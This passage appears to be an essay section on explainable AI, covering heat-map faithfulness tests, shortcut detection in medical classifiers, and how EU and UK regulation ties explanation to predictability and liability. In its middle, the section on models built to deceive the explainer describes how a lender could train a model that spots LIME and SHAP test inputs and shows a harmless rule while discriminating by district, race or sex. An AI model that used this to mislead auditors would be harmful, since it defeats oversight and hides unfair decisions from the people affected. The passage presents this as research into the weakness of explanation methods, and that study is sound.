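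A strange-looking map can also accurately show what the model used. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) gives the example of a model that recognises boats by the water around them. A faithful map would mark the water, and a reviewer who expected it to mark the boat would call it a failure.

### A case where the answer can be calculated

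In some networks, the last part is simple enough for researchers to calculate exactly what each position contributed. Draelos and Carin used such networks to show that Grad-CAM can mark positions that counted against the chosen category.

The fault arises because Grad-CAM averages the gradients of a feature map and multiplies the whole map by that average. Suppose the last convolutional layer has a single feature map, 2, 2 / 0, 0, where the slash separates the top row from the bottom. The gradients of the score for "dog" are 3, −1 / 0, 0, so their average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5.

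| | Top left cell | Top right cell |
|---|---|---|
| Value in the feature map | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient | 3 | −1 |
| Grad-CAM: value × average gradient | 1 | 1 |
| True contribution: value × own gradient | 6 | −2 |

The last row is exact if the rest of the network is linear, meaning it only multiplies each cell by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The gradients are then the weights. The top left cell added 6 points to the score for "dog" and the top right cell took 2 away, but Grad-CAM colours both equally. Setting the top right cell to zero would raise the score from 4 to 6.

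Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, leaves out the averaging and multiplies each cell by its own gradient before adding up the feature maps:

M(i, j) = Σ ∂y / ∂Aₖ(i, j) × Aₖ(i, j)

In the example this gives 6 and −2. Once the software has set negative values to zero, only the top left cell remains marked.

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM marks only positions that raised the score, if the software applies it to the last convolutional layer and exactly one fully connected layer follows. Neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM has a guarantee for networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, the network that Selvaraju and colleagues used most. Grad-CAM is as exact as HiResCAM for the type of network that Zhou and colleagues proposed, because averaging the gradients changes nothing there. Draelos and Carin count ResNets and DenseNets, two popular families, among these networks,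 so Grad-CAM's fault affects fewer classifiers than its popularity might suggest.

The guarantee also covers only whole grid cells, so it does not show which pixels in a cell's patch of the image produced that cell's contribution.

On real photographs, Grad-CAM's maps tend to look better even though the method is less faithful. Draelos and Carin showed online workers 250 pairs of maps, each pair made from the same network and image. For most categories, the workers judged the Grad-CAM maps larger, smoother and more focused on the named object. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly more with hand-drawn outlines of the objects (31.8% against 29.1% in one network, and 29.4% against 28.9% in another). Scoring the methods by overlap would therefore have favored the less faithful one. This weakens the original evidence for Grad-CAM, much of which came from drawing boxes around objects.

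In chest scans where a network had predicted lung problems, HiResCAM marked the lungs, while Grad-CAM marked the heart and the chest wall. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might have rejected the network because it seemed to rely on the wrong organ.

### Scrambling the model

Researchers can also test an explanation without knowing the right answer. If a heat map depends on what a network has learned, it should change when they destroy that learning.

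In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested in two ways whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back towards the input, and made a new heat map at each step. They also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess when it sees a new image, so its heat maps should differ from those of a properly trained one.

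Grad-CAM and maps of the plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, and their maps stayed almost the same no matter how much of the network the researchers scrambled. Selvaraju and colleagues had used Guided Grad-CAM in both of their human studies, so it is hard to know how much of what participants saw came from the networks' training.

The maps that failed can look convincing. Adebayo and colleagues found that they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture without using a trained model. A crisp outline of a bird may therefore come straight from the photograph, even though it seems to show that the network recognised the bird. With some other methods, the bird remained visible after the researchers scrambled several parts of the network, although the maps no longer matched the originals in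 which pixels counted for the category and which counted against it.

Passing the test is only a minimum requirement. In the worked example, Grad-CAM's map would change if the weights did, yet it is wrong about the top right cell. The result can also depend on how researchers measure the change. By one measure of visual similarity, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the choice of images matters too, since guided backpropagation also passed on pictures specially composed to contain several objects.

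*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the randomisation test to a vision transformer and found that the heat maps changed greatly. The paper takes this as a sign that the marked regions "are indeed what the model sees", but the test can only show that the maps depend on the model.

### Deleting what the map marks

A more direct test, called the deletion test, removes pixels from the image in the order a heat map ranks them, most important first, and records the score after each step. If removing the top tenth of the pixels lowers the score for "dog" from 0.9 to 0.3 with one map and only to 0.7 with another, the first map does better. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the most important pixels first, so a good map should make the score rise quickly.

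Both tests share a weakness with explanation methods that cover parts of the image. The score may fall because the picture looks odd rather than because the network has lost important evidence. ROAR avoids this problem by deleting the marked pixels throughout the training data and retraining the network. If the retrained network remains accurate, the deleted pixels were not needed for the task. However, the original network, whose output was to be explained, might still have used them.

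### Heat maps and radiologists

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) is the largest comparison of heat maps with doctors' judgements. It tested seven methods on networks that detect ten conditions or objects in chest X-rays, from fluid around the lungs to medical devices. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group of radiologists outlined the same things to show how closely experts can be expected to agree.

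Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods but worse than the second group of radiologists. The researchers measured overlap as the area inside both outlines divided by the area inside either. On average, Grad-CAM's overlap was 24.0% worse than the radiologists' in the article published in October 2022 (26.6% in an earlier version). Grad-CAM was 29.4% worse on a more lenient measure, which only required the highest point of the heat map to fall inside the reference outline.

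The averages combine very different results for different abnormalities. For lung lesions, Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2% worse than the radiologists', while for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, it was 56.1% better. The maps did worst on abnormalities that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places. They did better when the network's confidence was higher.

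Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* reported that heat maps "may not be yet ready for prime time". That is a fair warning for doctors who want to use a map to locate a lesion. But the study cannot show how accurately the maps show what the network used, because it compared them with radiologists' outlines of the abnormality.

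The network detected medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers almost perfectly, scoring 0.969 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Yet the highest point of the heat map fell on a device only 35.7% of the time. Grad-CAM may have missed the devices, or the network may have learned that patients with devices tend to be positioned differently, in which case the map could have been correct even where it marked something else. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the network or the heat map was at fault.

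### Shortcuts in COVID-19 classifiers

Heat maps are more useful when researchers treat them as suggestions and check them by experiment. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee did this with networks trained to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays.

The networks followed the approach of several published systems. The X-rays showing COVID-19 came mostly from scientific papers and websites, while those without it came from a single American hospital. The networks could therefore classify the images using any consistent difference between the two sources, such as cropping. They did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from a Spanish region.

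Heat maps suggested why. They sometimes marked the lungs, but they also marked the edges of the image, arrows drawn on it, and the letters that label the left and right sides of the body. The style of these letters differed between the two sources.

The researchers then swapped the letters between a pair of X-rays, one with COVID-19 and one without. Putting the positive image's letter on the negative image multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 for that image by about a million. The opposite swap divided the odds for the positive image by about 280. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and almost none had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to appear in the positive X-rays, also raised the odds sharply.

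This is much stronger evidence than the heat maps alone, because it shows that the output changes with the letters. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing a classifier at another hospital may not expose every shortcut. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network that recognises a patient's sex from the X-ray will seem partly able to detect the disease at both.

The choice of heat map can affect what researchers notice. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* applied Grad-CAM and a finer gradient-based method to the same network. Both highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart, where a doctor might look. The finer maps also highlighted monitor wires, breathing tubes and written annotations, which someone using only Grad-CAM could have overlooked.

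### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The best-known success of this kind is *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* (2019), by Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. The researchers' heat maps showed that a classifier was recognising horses partly by a copyright notice that appeared on many of the horse photographs. The classifier stopped reporting a horse when they removed the notice from a horse picture, and it reported a horse when they pasted the notice onto a picture of a car. They also used software to group thousands of heat maps by similarity, so that people could spot an unusual strategy without looking at every map.

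The copyright notice, the snow behind the wolves and the letters on the X-rays were easy to recognise once a heat map had marked them. It is less clear whether heat maps help when the shortcut is harder to see or does not appear in the images being inspected.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by planting shortcuts in training data. In one set of hand X-rays, they added a hospital tag to every image in the pre-puberty category. In other training data, they added a pattern of stripes or blurred the background. To confirm that a network had learned a shortcut, they added the shortcut to new images and checked that the network switched more than 85% of them to the matching category. They also trained networks without the shortcuts, and for these the figure stayed below 10%. Because they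 had planted the shortcuts, they knew what a correct explanation should mark, which most researchers do not.

When the researchers knew which shortcut to look for and used images that contained it, the heat maps could reveal a tag or stripes but worked less well for the blur. To imitate an engineer who suspects nothing, they also compared maps from faulty and clean networks on images without the shortcut, but the maps did not reliably show which network was faulty. Heat maps could also raise false alarms by marking a tag that a clean network was not using.

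In one experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, said whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw heat maps, some saw other kinds of explanation, and some saw only the classifier's outputs. None of the explanations helped people who had not been warned about a possible shortcut. Among those who had been warned, only one type helped, and only when the shortcut was visible. That type measures how much the output depends on a concept the user chooses, such as stripes, so the user must already suspect the right one.

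The study tested pixel-level gradient heat maps, but not Grad-CAM or LIME. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also reported a more positive result, that explanations often contain substantial information about a model's reliance on a shortcut, but in a form that people usually cannot see. Software might therefore detect some shortcuts from heat maps that look normal to a person.

Reassuring heat maps give a regulator only weak evidence that a classifier has no shortcuts. Comparing the classifier's results across hospitals, scanners or patient groups may reveal a problem that nobody thought to look for in the maps, but it will miss shortcuts that work equally well everywhere.

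### Models built to deceive the explainer

The errors described so far are accidental, but a company with something to hide could design its model to produce misleading explanations, as Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*.

The trick exploits the fact that LIME and SHAP test a model on altered versions of a person's data. Many of these are unrealistic, such as a 20-year-old who has spent 25 years in the same job. A company can therefore train a second model to tell real applicants from altered ones, and use it to switch between two rules:

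- If the data looks real, refuse everyone from a certain district.
- If the data looks altered, refuse everyone who asks for too large a loan.

LIME and SHAP mostly trigger the second rule, so they identify loan size as the main factor, even though the bank refuses every real applicant from the district. Slack and colleagues built models like this using data on criminal reoffending and on credit. The models decided real cases by race or sex, but the explanations often listed harmless features as the main reasons.

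SHAP was harder to deceive than LIME. Sovrano and colleagues, drawing on earlier literature, likewise rate LIME 1 out of 5 for resistance to manipulation and SHAP 4. A 4 means SHAP does better than most of the methods they compared, but that is not much protection against a company determined to cheat.

An inspector who examined the model independently could catch a lie like the nightclub bouncer's, but here an inspector could run LIME on the bank's real model and still get the wrong answer. It would be safer to compare decisions for real applicants who differ only in their district, or to read the code and look for the part that detects altered data. Both checks require more access than a customer has, which is one reason the CJEU's procedure for handing secret material to an authority or court matters.

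A company may be able to choose the explanation that is hardest to challenge without building a special model, if several explanation methods give different answers and the law does not specify which method to use. It has an obvious reason to do so when the explanation is meant to show whether it broke the law.

### Disagreement between explanations and between tests

Different methods often give different explanations for the same output, which researchers call the disagreement problem. The disagreement is sometimes minor. *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, a study of tuberculosis screening, made heat maps of the same X-rays with Grad-CAM and another method, XRAI. The two methods usually marked similar regions but occasionally differed in how large an area they marked and how strongly.

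The tests used to choose the most faithful explanation also disagree with one another. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) constructs a four-feature model and three explanations of the same output, each of which is the most faithful by a different standard.

Suppose four facts about a loan applicant, A to D, together give her a risk score of 20. Each explanation gives every fact a number, and the bank tells her the two facts with the highest numbers.

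| Facts named | Error in predicting the effect of removing one fact (lower is better) | Score with only the named facts (higher is better) | Fall in the score without the named facts (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| B and C | 25.5 | 7 | 15 |
| C and D | 28 | 6 | 19 |

The explanation that names A and B perfectly predicts what would happen if any one fact were removed. Removing A alone lowers the score by 12 points, more than removing any other fact. But A has most of its effect when C and D are also present, so A and B by themselves produce a score of only 1. B and C are the pair that produces the highest score alone, and C and D are the pair whose removal lowers the score most. All these results are correct, so more careful measurement would not settle which explanation is best.

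Shanklin and colleagues argue that calling an explanation "faithful" is incomplete without stating what the explanation claims. "These were the reasons" could mean that the refusal depended on the named facts, that they were enough to cause it, or that the numbers can be used to predict the effect of changing each one. They analyse eight published measures of faithfulness and find that the measures differ in choices of this kind. They also quote a 2025 study of such measures, which concluded that some "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

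Shanklin and colleagues apply the argument to a method that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in refusal notices. It uses Shapley values to compare the applicant with an approved customer. The bank's illustration uses a customer with a strong record, but Shanklin and colleagues think someone who only just qualifies would be a better choice. A notice is supposed to explain why the applicant was refused instead of approved, and one of the methods in the CFPB's commentary makes a similar comparison.

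They find it harder to say what the method should do when two facts matter only in combination. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4 points, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 points equally, 2 to each fact, so a notice with two reasons would name the late payments and the enquiries. Yet if the bank had recorded either of the other two facts wrongly, correcting it would lower the score by the full 4 points, and the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

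Ranking each fact by the effect of changing it alone would work in this case but fail in another. Suppose the 4-point penalty applies if either fact is present. Correcting just one would make no difference, so the ranking would give no weight to either, although together they account for the whole penalty. American law requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons but does not specify how to rank facts that work in combination. A lender can therefore use a reasonable method, report its result honestly and still leave out the fact the applicant most needed to know.

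## Why do regulators tie explanation to predictability?

An explanation covers an output that a system has already produced, but regulators mostly worry about what the system will do next. Official documents on AI often treat explanation and predictability together, as though people who understood a system could also predict its behaviour.

### Opacity and unpredictability in the official texts

The European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI lists "opacity ('black box-effect'), complexity, unpredictability and partially autonomous behaviour" among the features that can make it hard to verify compliance with EU law and to enforce it. An authority that cannot find out how a system reached a decision may be unable to tell whether the decision broke the rules, and the person affected may have no evidence to take to court.

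A year later, the European Commission published an impact assessment for the planned AI Act that kept both words but defined them separately. It described opacity as the limited ability of the human mind to understand how certain systems work. It attributed unpredictability to systems that keep learning while in use and may change their behaviour in unforeseen ways. A system can have one fault without the other. A bank's neural network is opaque, but once the engineers stop training it, it will normally give the same application the same score every time. If the bank instead used a points table and recalculated the weights every night from the latest defaults, anyone could read the table, but an applicant would not know what her score would be next month. Explaining the network would help with its opacity, but making the table more predictable would require a rule about when the bank may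 change it.

Unpredictability is less prominent in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, the 2021 draft of the Act. It appears in a summary of conclusions from the Council of the EU, which had asked for action on "a certain degree of unpredictability". The Commission's own list of worrying characteristics includes opacity, complexity, dependency on data and autonomous behaviour, but not unpredictability. *Recital 72*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, justifies the final Act's transparency rules by the "opacity and complexity" of certain systems.

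The Act's binding articles still require considerable foresight. Under Article 13, the provider of a high-risk system must make it transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output. The instructions must state the system's expected accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it, and any changes to the system that the provider has planned in advance. They must describe the system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable". Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system can understand its limits and notice "unexpected performance". Most of this is error-rate predictability, as described in the first section, and a provider could supply much of it from test results. Neither article applies yet, as both are among the high-risk rules that the EU has postponed. For AI in regulated products such as machinery, the European Parliament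 and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets an even later start date of 2 August 2028.

The British government's 2023 policy paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* identifies AI by its adaptivity, meaning that systems infer patterns from data that people often cannot discern, and its autonomy, meaning that some systems act without a human's express intent or continuing control. According to the paper, this combination can make a system's outputs hard to explain, predict or control.

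*Explaining the Black Box* (de Streel, Bibal and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2019 EU regulation that required online platforms to tell the businesses selling through them which main parameters determined their ranking in search results. One stated aim was "to improve predictability for business users". A hotel that knows a booking site ranks by price and guest ratings can estimate how better reviews would affect its ranking, even if it never sees the algorithm.

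Banking supervisors came to the issue through rules on financial models. Under these rules, banks are generally expected to understand the models they rely on and to know where those models stop being reliable. In *Managing Explanations* (2025), Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues at the Financial Stability Institute, which supports financial supervisors around the world, point out that such rules are hard to satisfy with complex AI and that post-hoc explanations can be inaccurate or unstable. They suggest that supervisors could accept less explainability in return for better performance if the bank manages the risks. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, one option they discuss is a minimum result, or floor. A floor makes the result partly predictable without any explanation, because the bank's required capital cannot fall below it whatever the model computes.

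In *A Risk-based Approach to AI Regulation*, Grieman and Early (2023) state the common assumption that whoever is responsible for an AI system, whether its developer or a regulator, can meet that responsibility only if they understand why it makes its decisions and can predict its future ones with some accuracy. Official texts seldom explain why understanding a system's decisions should make it possible to predict them. Philosophers and lawyers have offered several reasons, some much older than AI.

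### Explanation as prediction after the fact

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) that explanation and prediction have the same logical form. On their account, to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and the conditions that preceded it. Someone who knows those laws and conditions in advance can use the same deduction to predict the event. They concluded that an explanation is not fully adequate unless someone who had it in time could have used it to predict what happened.

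The points table from the loan example fits this account exactly. The "laws" are the weights and the threshold of 90 points, and the facts are the applicant's data. The refusal follows from these, so she could have worked it out the day before she applied.

The philosopher Michael Scriven replied in 1959 that people often explain things they could not have predicted. His best-known example is paresis, a form of paralysis that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and in only a small share of them. A doctor can explain a patient's paresis by citing the syphilis, but should predict that a given patient with syphilis will not develop paresis, since most don't. Hempel answered that syphilis by itself is not an adequate explanation. It is one necessary condition, and a full explanation would include whatever distinguishes the few patients who become paralysed from the rest.

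Both sides have a point, and the notices that lenders send to refused applicants show why it matters which kind of explanation a regulator has in mind. Suppose the bank tells the woman that it refused her because of her missed payment and her income. This is an explanation of Scriven's kind, which names things that counted against her. She cannot use it to predict the outcome for other applicants, or even for herself. Another applicant with a missed payment and the same five years of service would pass if he earned £45,000. She would have failed even without the missed payment, because she would have scored 75 points and needed 90. To predict these outcomes, she needs an explanation of Hempel's kind, which includes the rule.

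The neural network also has a complete rule. Its parameters take the place of the laws, the applicant's data are the facts, and the score follows by arithmetic, so in Hempel and Oppenheim's sense the network is as explainable and predictable as the points table. But only a computer can do the arithmetic, and predictability in the ISO/IEC definition concerns what people expect. The CJEU did not accept a complex formula as an explanation for the same reason. The argument from logical form shows that a sufficiently complete explanation yields predictions, but not that an explanation short enough for a person to read will do so.

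### Explanations that make checkable claims

In *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), a group of computer scientists and lawyers led by Finale Doshi-Velez and Mason Kortz connected short explanations with prediction. They asked what courts and officials want when they demand an explanation from a human decision-maker, and found that an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently or two different cases came out the same.

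These questions are all about how the output depends on the facts. Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore require that an explanation correctly state how the outcome would change if a given fact changed, a property they call counterfactual faithfulness. An inspector can check this without tracing the flow of numbers inside the model. If the bank says that an income of £45,000 would have been enough, the inspector can enter £45,000 and see whether the system approves the loan.

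An explanation under this definition is a small set of predictions, so it must have some predictive value. The same is true of the CJEU's suggestion about varying the applicant's data. But the definition guarantees this link between explanation and prediction only for variations on one case. From the bank's statement, the woman can predict her own result at £45,000 with everything else unchanged. She cannot predict her neighbour's result, and the inspector learns nothing about how many approved borrowers will default. Even a thousand such explanations, each accurate about a different person, might not provide a rule that anyone could apply to the next person.

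The definition gives regulators a useful test because it rules out explanations that contain no checkable claim. For example, "We assessed your overall profile" is compatible with any result for any applicant. A heat map alone is not much better, since it does not show what would happen if the marked region changed.

### Reasons as commitments

People also use reasons to plan. In ordinary life they can do this because a reason commits the person who gives it, as the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995). A reason is more general than the decision it supports. If a loan officer refuses someone "because you missed a payment in the past two years", that reason applies to everybody who missed a payment in that period. If the officer lends to the next such person, the first applicant can fairly ask what the difference was. Schauer regards the commitment as provisional,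 since another consideration may outweigh the reason in a later case, but the officer still has to account for departing from it.

The Cardiff University blog post *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation* (2024) argues for a legal right to explanation partly because knowing how decisions are made helps people prepare for them. A pupil who knows that a university considers maths grades and community service can work on both for several years before applying. People hoping for a mortgage or citizenship can also prepare if they know the criteria, even when those criteria are entirely fair and there is no mistake to find.

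The wish to look consistent and the prospect of a complaint hold the loan officer to a stated reason. A post-hoc explanation does not constrain a model in this way, because it is not an input to the model. In the earlier example of a lender that used only income and debt, a truthful attribution could name high debt as the main reason for refusing a low-income applicant, depending on the baseline. The next applicant might have equally high debt but a high income, and the model would approve him with 60 points. An officer who had blamed debt would at least have to explain that income made up for it. The model computes each score without using earlier explanations, and after retraining it may give the first applicant a different score too.

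A bank can bind itself to the explanations it gives. It could publish its reasons as a lending policy and overrule its model whenever the two conflict, or it could honour the ranges on an Explanation Card of the kind Günther and colleagues propose. Applicants could then plan, but they would be relying on the bank's commitment rather than on the model. The bank would also sometimes have to make a loan against its model's recommendation.

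Gyevnar and colleagues cite Jongepier and Keymolen's view that if people had a right to reasons when a human made the decision, automating it must not take that right away. If Schauer is correct, an official who gave reasons also made a commitment about later cases, so a system that produces equally good sentences without that commitment gives the person less than she had before. Gyevnar and colleagues also report Edwards and Veale's warning that a right to explanation may be illusory. Edwards and Veale worry that the law could end up permitting poor automated decisions as long as the affected person receives some explanation, even one they cannot use to contest the result.

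### Inputs that nobody has tested

A regulator's interest differs from an applicant's because the regulator has to form a view about every case the system might handle. Testing them all is impossible. If a credit model uses 20 facts and each can take 10 values, there are 10²⁰ possible applicants, and a computer checking a million per second would need about three million years.

A regulator can learn a lot from a sample. If 8% of borrowers in a random sample of 1,000 past loans defaulted, the rate among all such loans is probably within about 1.7 percentage points of that. But the estimate applies to new borrowers only if they resemble the old ones, and it provides very little information about rare combinations of facts. The Commission's impact assessment calls unexpected or confusing inputs "edge cases" and gives the example of a self-driving vehicle whose image recognition fails in an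 unusual road situation.

Grieman and Early argue that this is where knowing how a system works becomes necessary. They describe a classifier that distinguishes tigers from polar bears by the colour of the background. If 95 out of 100 test photographs show a tiger on grass or a bear on snow, the classifier scores 95%, which a regulator might well find acceptable. A regulator who knew the rule and not just the score would expect the classifier to fail on nearly every tiger in a snowy enclosure, even without seeing any photographs of one.

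Knowing the mechanism therefore justifies expectations that testing cannot, and this is the most persuasive reason for linking explanation to predictability. This argument is strongest for readable models. Anyone can see from the points table that a missed payment never raises any applicant's score, even if no tester thought of that applicant's circumstances.

Using post-hoc explanations to predict a model's behaviour tends to be circular. An explanation supports expectations about untested inputs only if it is faithful for those inputs, but researchers usually check faithfulness by running the model on inputs they have chosen. Adebayo and colleagues planted shortcuts in training data and found that heat maps did not reliably reveal a shortcut when it was absent from the images people inspected. A regulator relying on those heat maps would have had an explanation for every test image but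 no warning that the model could fail on images containing the shortcut.

Regulators have sometimes accepted substitutes for explanation. The expert group that advised the Commission in 2019 conceded that explaining why a model produced a particular output "is not always possible". In the passage that de Streel and colleagues quote, the group proposed other measures for such cases, including traceability, audits and open communication about what the system can do. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, has since gained the power to order companies under its supervision to explain their systems and give it access to them. With access, it can run its own tests if the explanations are unconvincing.

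### What someone could have foreseen

Courts have a separate reason to care about prediction, because legal fault often depends on what a person could reasonably have foreseen. Grieman and Early illustrate this with *Blyth v Birmingham Waterworks*, an English case from 1856. An exceptionally severe frost damaged a fire hydrant that had worked for 25 years, and water flooded the claimant's premises. The water company was not liable, because a reasonable company would not have prepared for something so unlikely.

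When courts apply this principle to AI, they can avoid rewarding ignorance by asking what a reasonable developer would have foreseen. Otherwise, a developer who never investigated how its system worked could escape liability for an accident that a more careful competitor would have foreseen and had to pay for. Harm can also usually count as foreseeable even if the exact sequence of events was not. For example, the maker of a self-driving car can foresee that its software will misidentify some objects without knowing which ones. This kind of foresight is closer to knowing an error rate than to predicting a single case, and a developer can gain it through testing.

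A victim also needs an explanation to prove what happened. The Commission's White Paper warned that people harmed by AI might not have effective access to the evidence they need to build a case. Under the EU's 1985 rules on defective products, a claimant had to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Someone hit by a self-driving car could easily show the injury but might have no way to show what was wrong with the software.

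Directive 2024/2853, the revised Product Liability Directive, deals with this mainly by changing who has to prove what. As adopted, it covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It counts software as a product. A claimant who has presented a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and the court may require it in a form that is easy to understand. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions.

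A recital adds that a claimant does not have to explain the AI system's characteristics to benefit from the rule on excessive difficulty. Another says that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Liability under the directive does not depend on fault, so a manufacturer cannot avoid it simply by showing that it did not predict what its product would do. One defence is closer to the old idea of foreseeability: member states generally have to exempt manufacturers from liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence depends on the general state of that knowledge, not on what the particular company understood about its model.

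Liability under the directive thus depends less on explanation than supposed. A victim of an opaque system may still be compensated, and the company that chose the system bears the cost of its opacity, which gives the company a reason to make its systems easier to explain. However, the directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, so it does not help the woman who was refused a loan. National law still governs claims that depend on fault. The Commission had proposed a directive to ease such claims over AI but withdrew it in 2025.

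The 2026 amendments to the AI Act contain a rule that depends on whether an outcome is foreseeable and requires no explanation of how the system works. From 2 December 2026, the rule bans providers from marketing systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose and, according to a recital, systems that lack adequate safeguards and for which such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". An inspector can establish such an outcome by repeatedly entering the same kinds of request and looking at the results, without knowing anything about the network that produces them.

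Phoebe Moore, a professor who works on the European standards for the AI Act, doubts that regulation can rely so heavily on foreseeability. In the Institute for the Future of Work's *Inside the Black Box* (2025), Moore argues that rules built around a system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse presuppose predictable machines, and that nobody can quantify a risk when the hazards are unpredictable. This is a serious problem for systems that keep learning in use. But Moore overstates how many of them there are by reading the Act's definition of AI to require that a system adapt after deployment. The definition says only that a system "may exhibit adaptiveness", so it also covers a credit model that never changes after training, and a bank can measure that model's risks in the ordinary way.

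### Knowing when to step in

Article 14 of the AI Act relies on people to catch what testing has missed. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. They can notice "unexpected performance" only if they know what to expect, so human oversight depends on predictability almost by definition.

Human review of automated decisions does not obviously depend on explanation. Suppose a bank's software makes 1,000 decisions a day, 80 of them wrong, and a loan officer has time to review 100. If the officer picks cases at random and recognises every mistake, the reviews will catch about 8. If the software instead flags the 100 cases in which it is least certain, and 40 of these are wrong, the officer will catch 40. The flag helps by predicting where the errors are, without explaining any of the decisions.

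An explanation can help with the next step, once the officer has opened a file. If it shows that the software counted one debt twice, she can correct the score. But explanations help her spot errors only if those for wrong decisions look different from those for right ones. A heat map that marks the lungs on every X-ray, whether or not the diagnosis is correct, gives a doctor no reason to doubt any particular diagnosis. Experiments on whether explanations improve people's judgement have had mixed results.

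The time available for reading an explanation also matters. A loan officer can spend ten minutes on one before telling the customer anything. A driver who has two seconds to take the wheel of a partly automated car cannot read about why the software misjudged the road. An early warning that the car is approaching conditions the software handles badly would help the driver more.

### Rules that people can follow but not make sense of

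The arguments so far depend on the assumption that people who know a system's rule understand its decision. Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas challenged this in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), which separates two complaints that critics of AI tend to merge. One is that a model is inscrutable, meaning that people cannot understand its rules, and the other is that it is nonintuitive, meaning that they can understand the rules but cannot see why those rules should have anything to do with what is being decided.

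Suppose the bank adds a line to its points table that takes off 20 points if the applicant's phone battery is below a fifth full when she applies. The rule is short and the woman can predict its effect exactly, but she would still feel that nobody had told her why she was refused. Perhaps people with flat batteries default more often in the bank's data. Perhaps a low battery reflects something else, such as long shifts away from a socket, and the rule works against people in certain jobs. She cannot tell from the rule itself. Selbst and Barocas recommend that companies document how they developed a model and why they made the choices they did, so that outsiders have more than intuition to judge it by.

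This creates two problems for regulators who equate explanation with predictability. The battery rule makes each individual decision fully predictable but lacks what many people want from an explanation. And a rule that does make sense can encourage unjustified predictions. If the bank tells the woman that her missed payment counted against her, she may assume that it rewards reliability in general and that years of punctual rent payments will help, but the points table doesn't include rent. She has filled the gaps in the explanation with her own idea of how a sensible lender thinks, and the more natural an explanation sounds, the less likely she is to notice that she is guessing.

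### When the wrong people can predict

The battery rule also shows what companies fear from disclosure. Within a week of its publication, every applicant would charge their phone.

The law itself reflects this fear. The 2019 regulation on online platforms was meant to help businesses predict their rankings, but it did not oblige platforms to reveal information that would, with reasonable certainty, let someone deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results. The Cardiff post also treats gaming as a valid concern to weigh against the benefits of explanation.

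How much harm gaming does depends on the rule. An applicant who learns that missed payments lower her score, and so pays her bills on time, becomes a better borrower, which also benefits the bank. Charging her phone raises her score without changing her risk. Suppose 100 applicants pass under the secret rule and 8 of them default. After the bank publishes the rule, another 25 pass because they charged their phones, and 10 of those default. The bank now has 18 defaults among 125 borrowers, or 14.4%, where it had expected 8%. Publication has helped applicants predict the bank's decisions but made the bank worse at predicting its losses, so a regulator who demands predictability has to specify whether it means predictability for applicants or for the bank.

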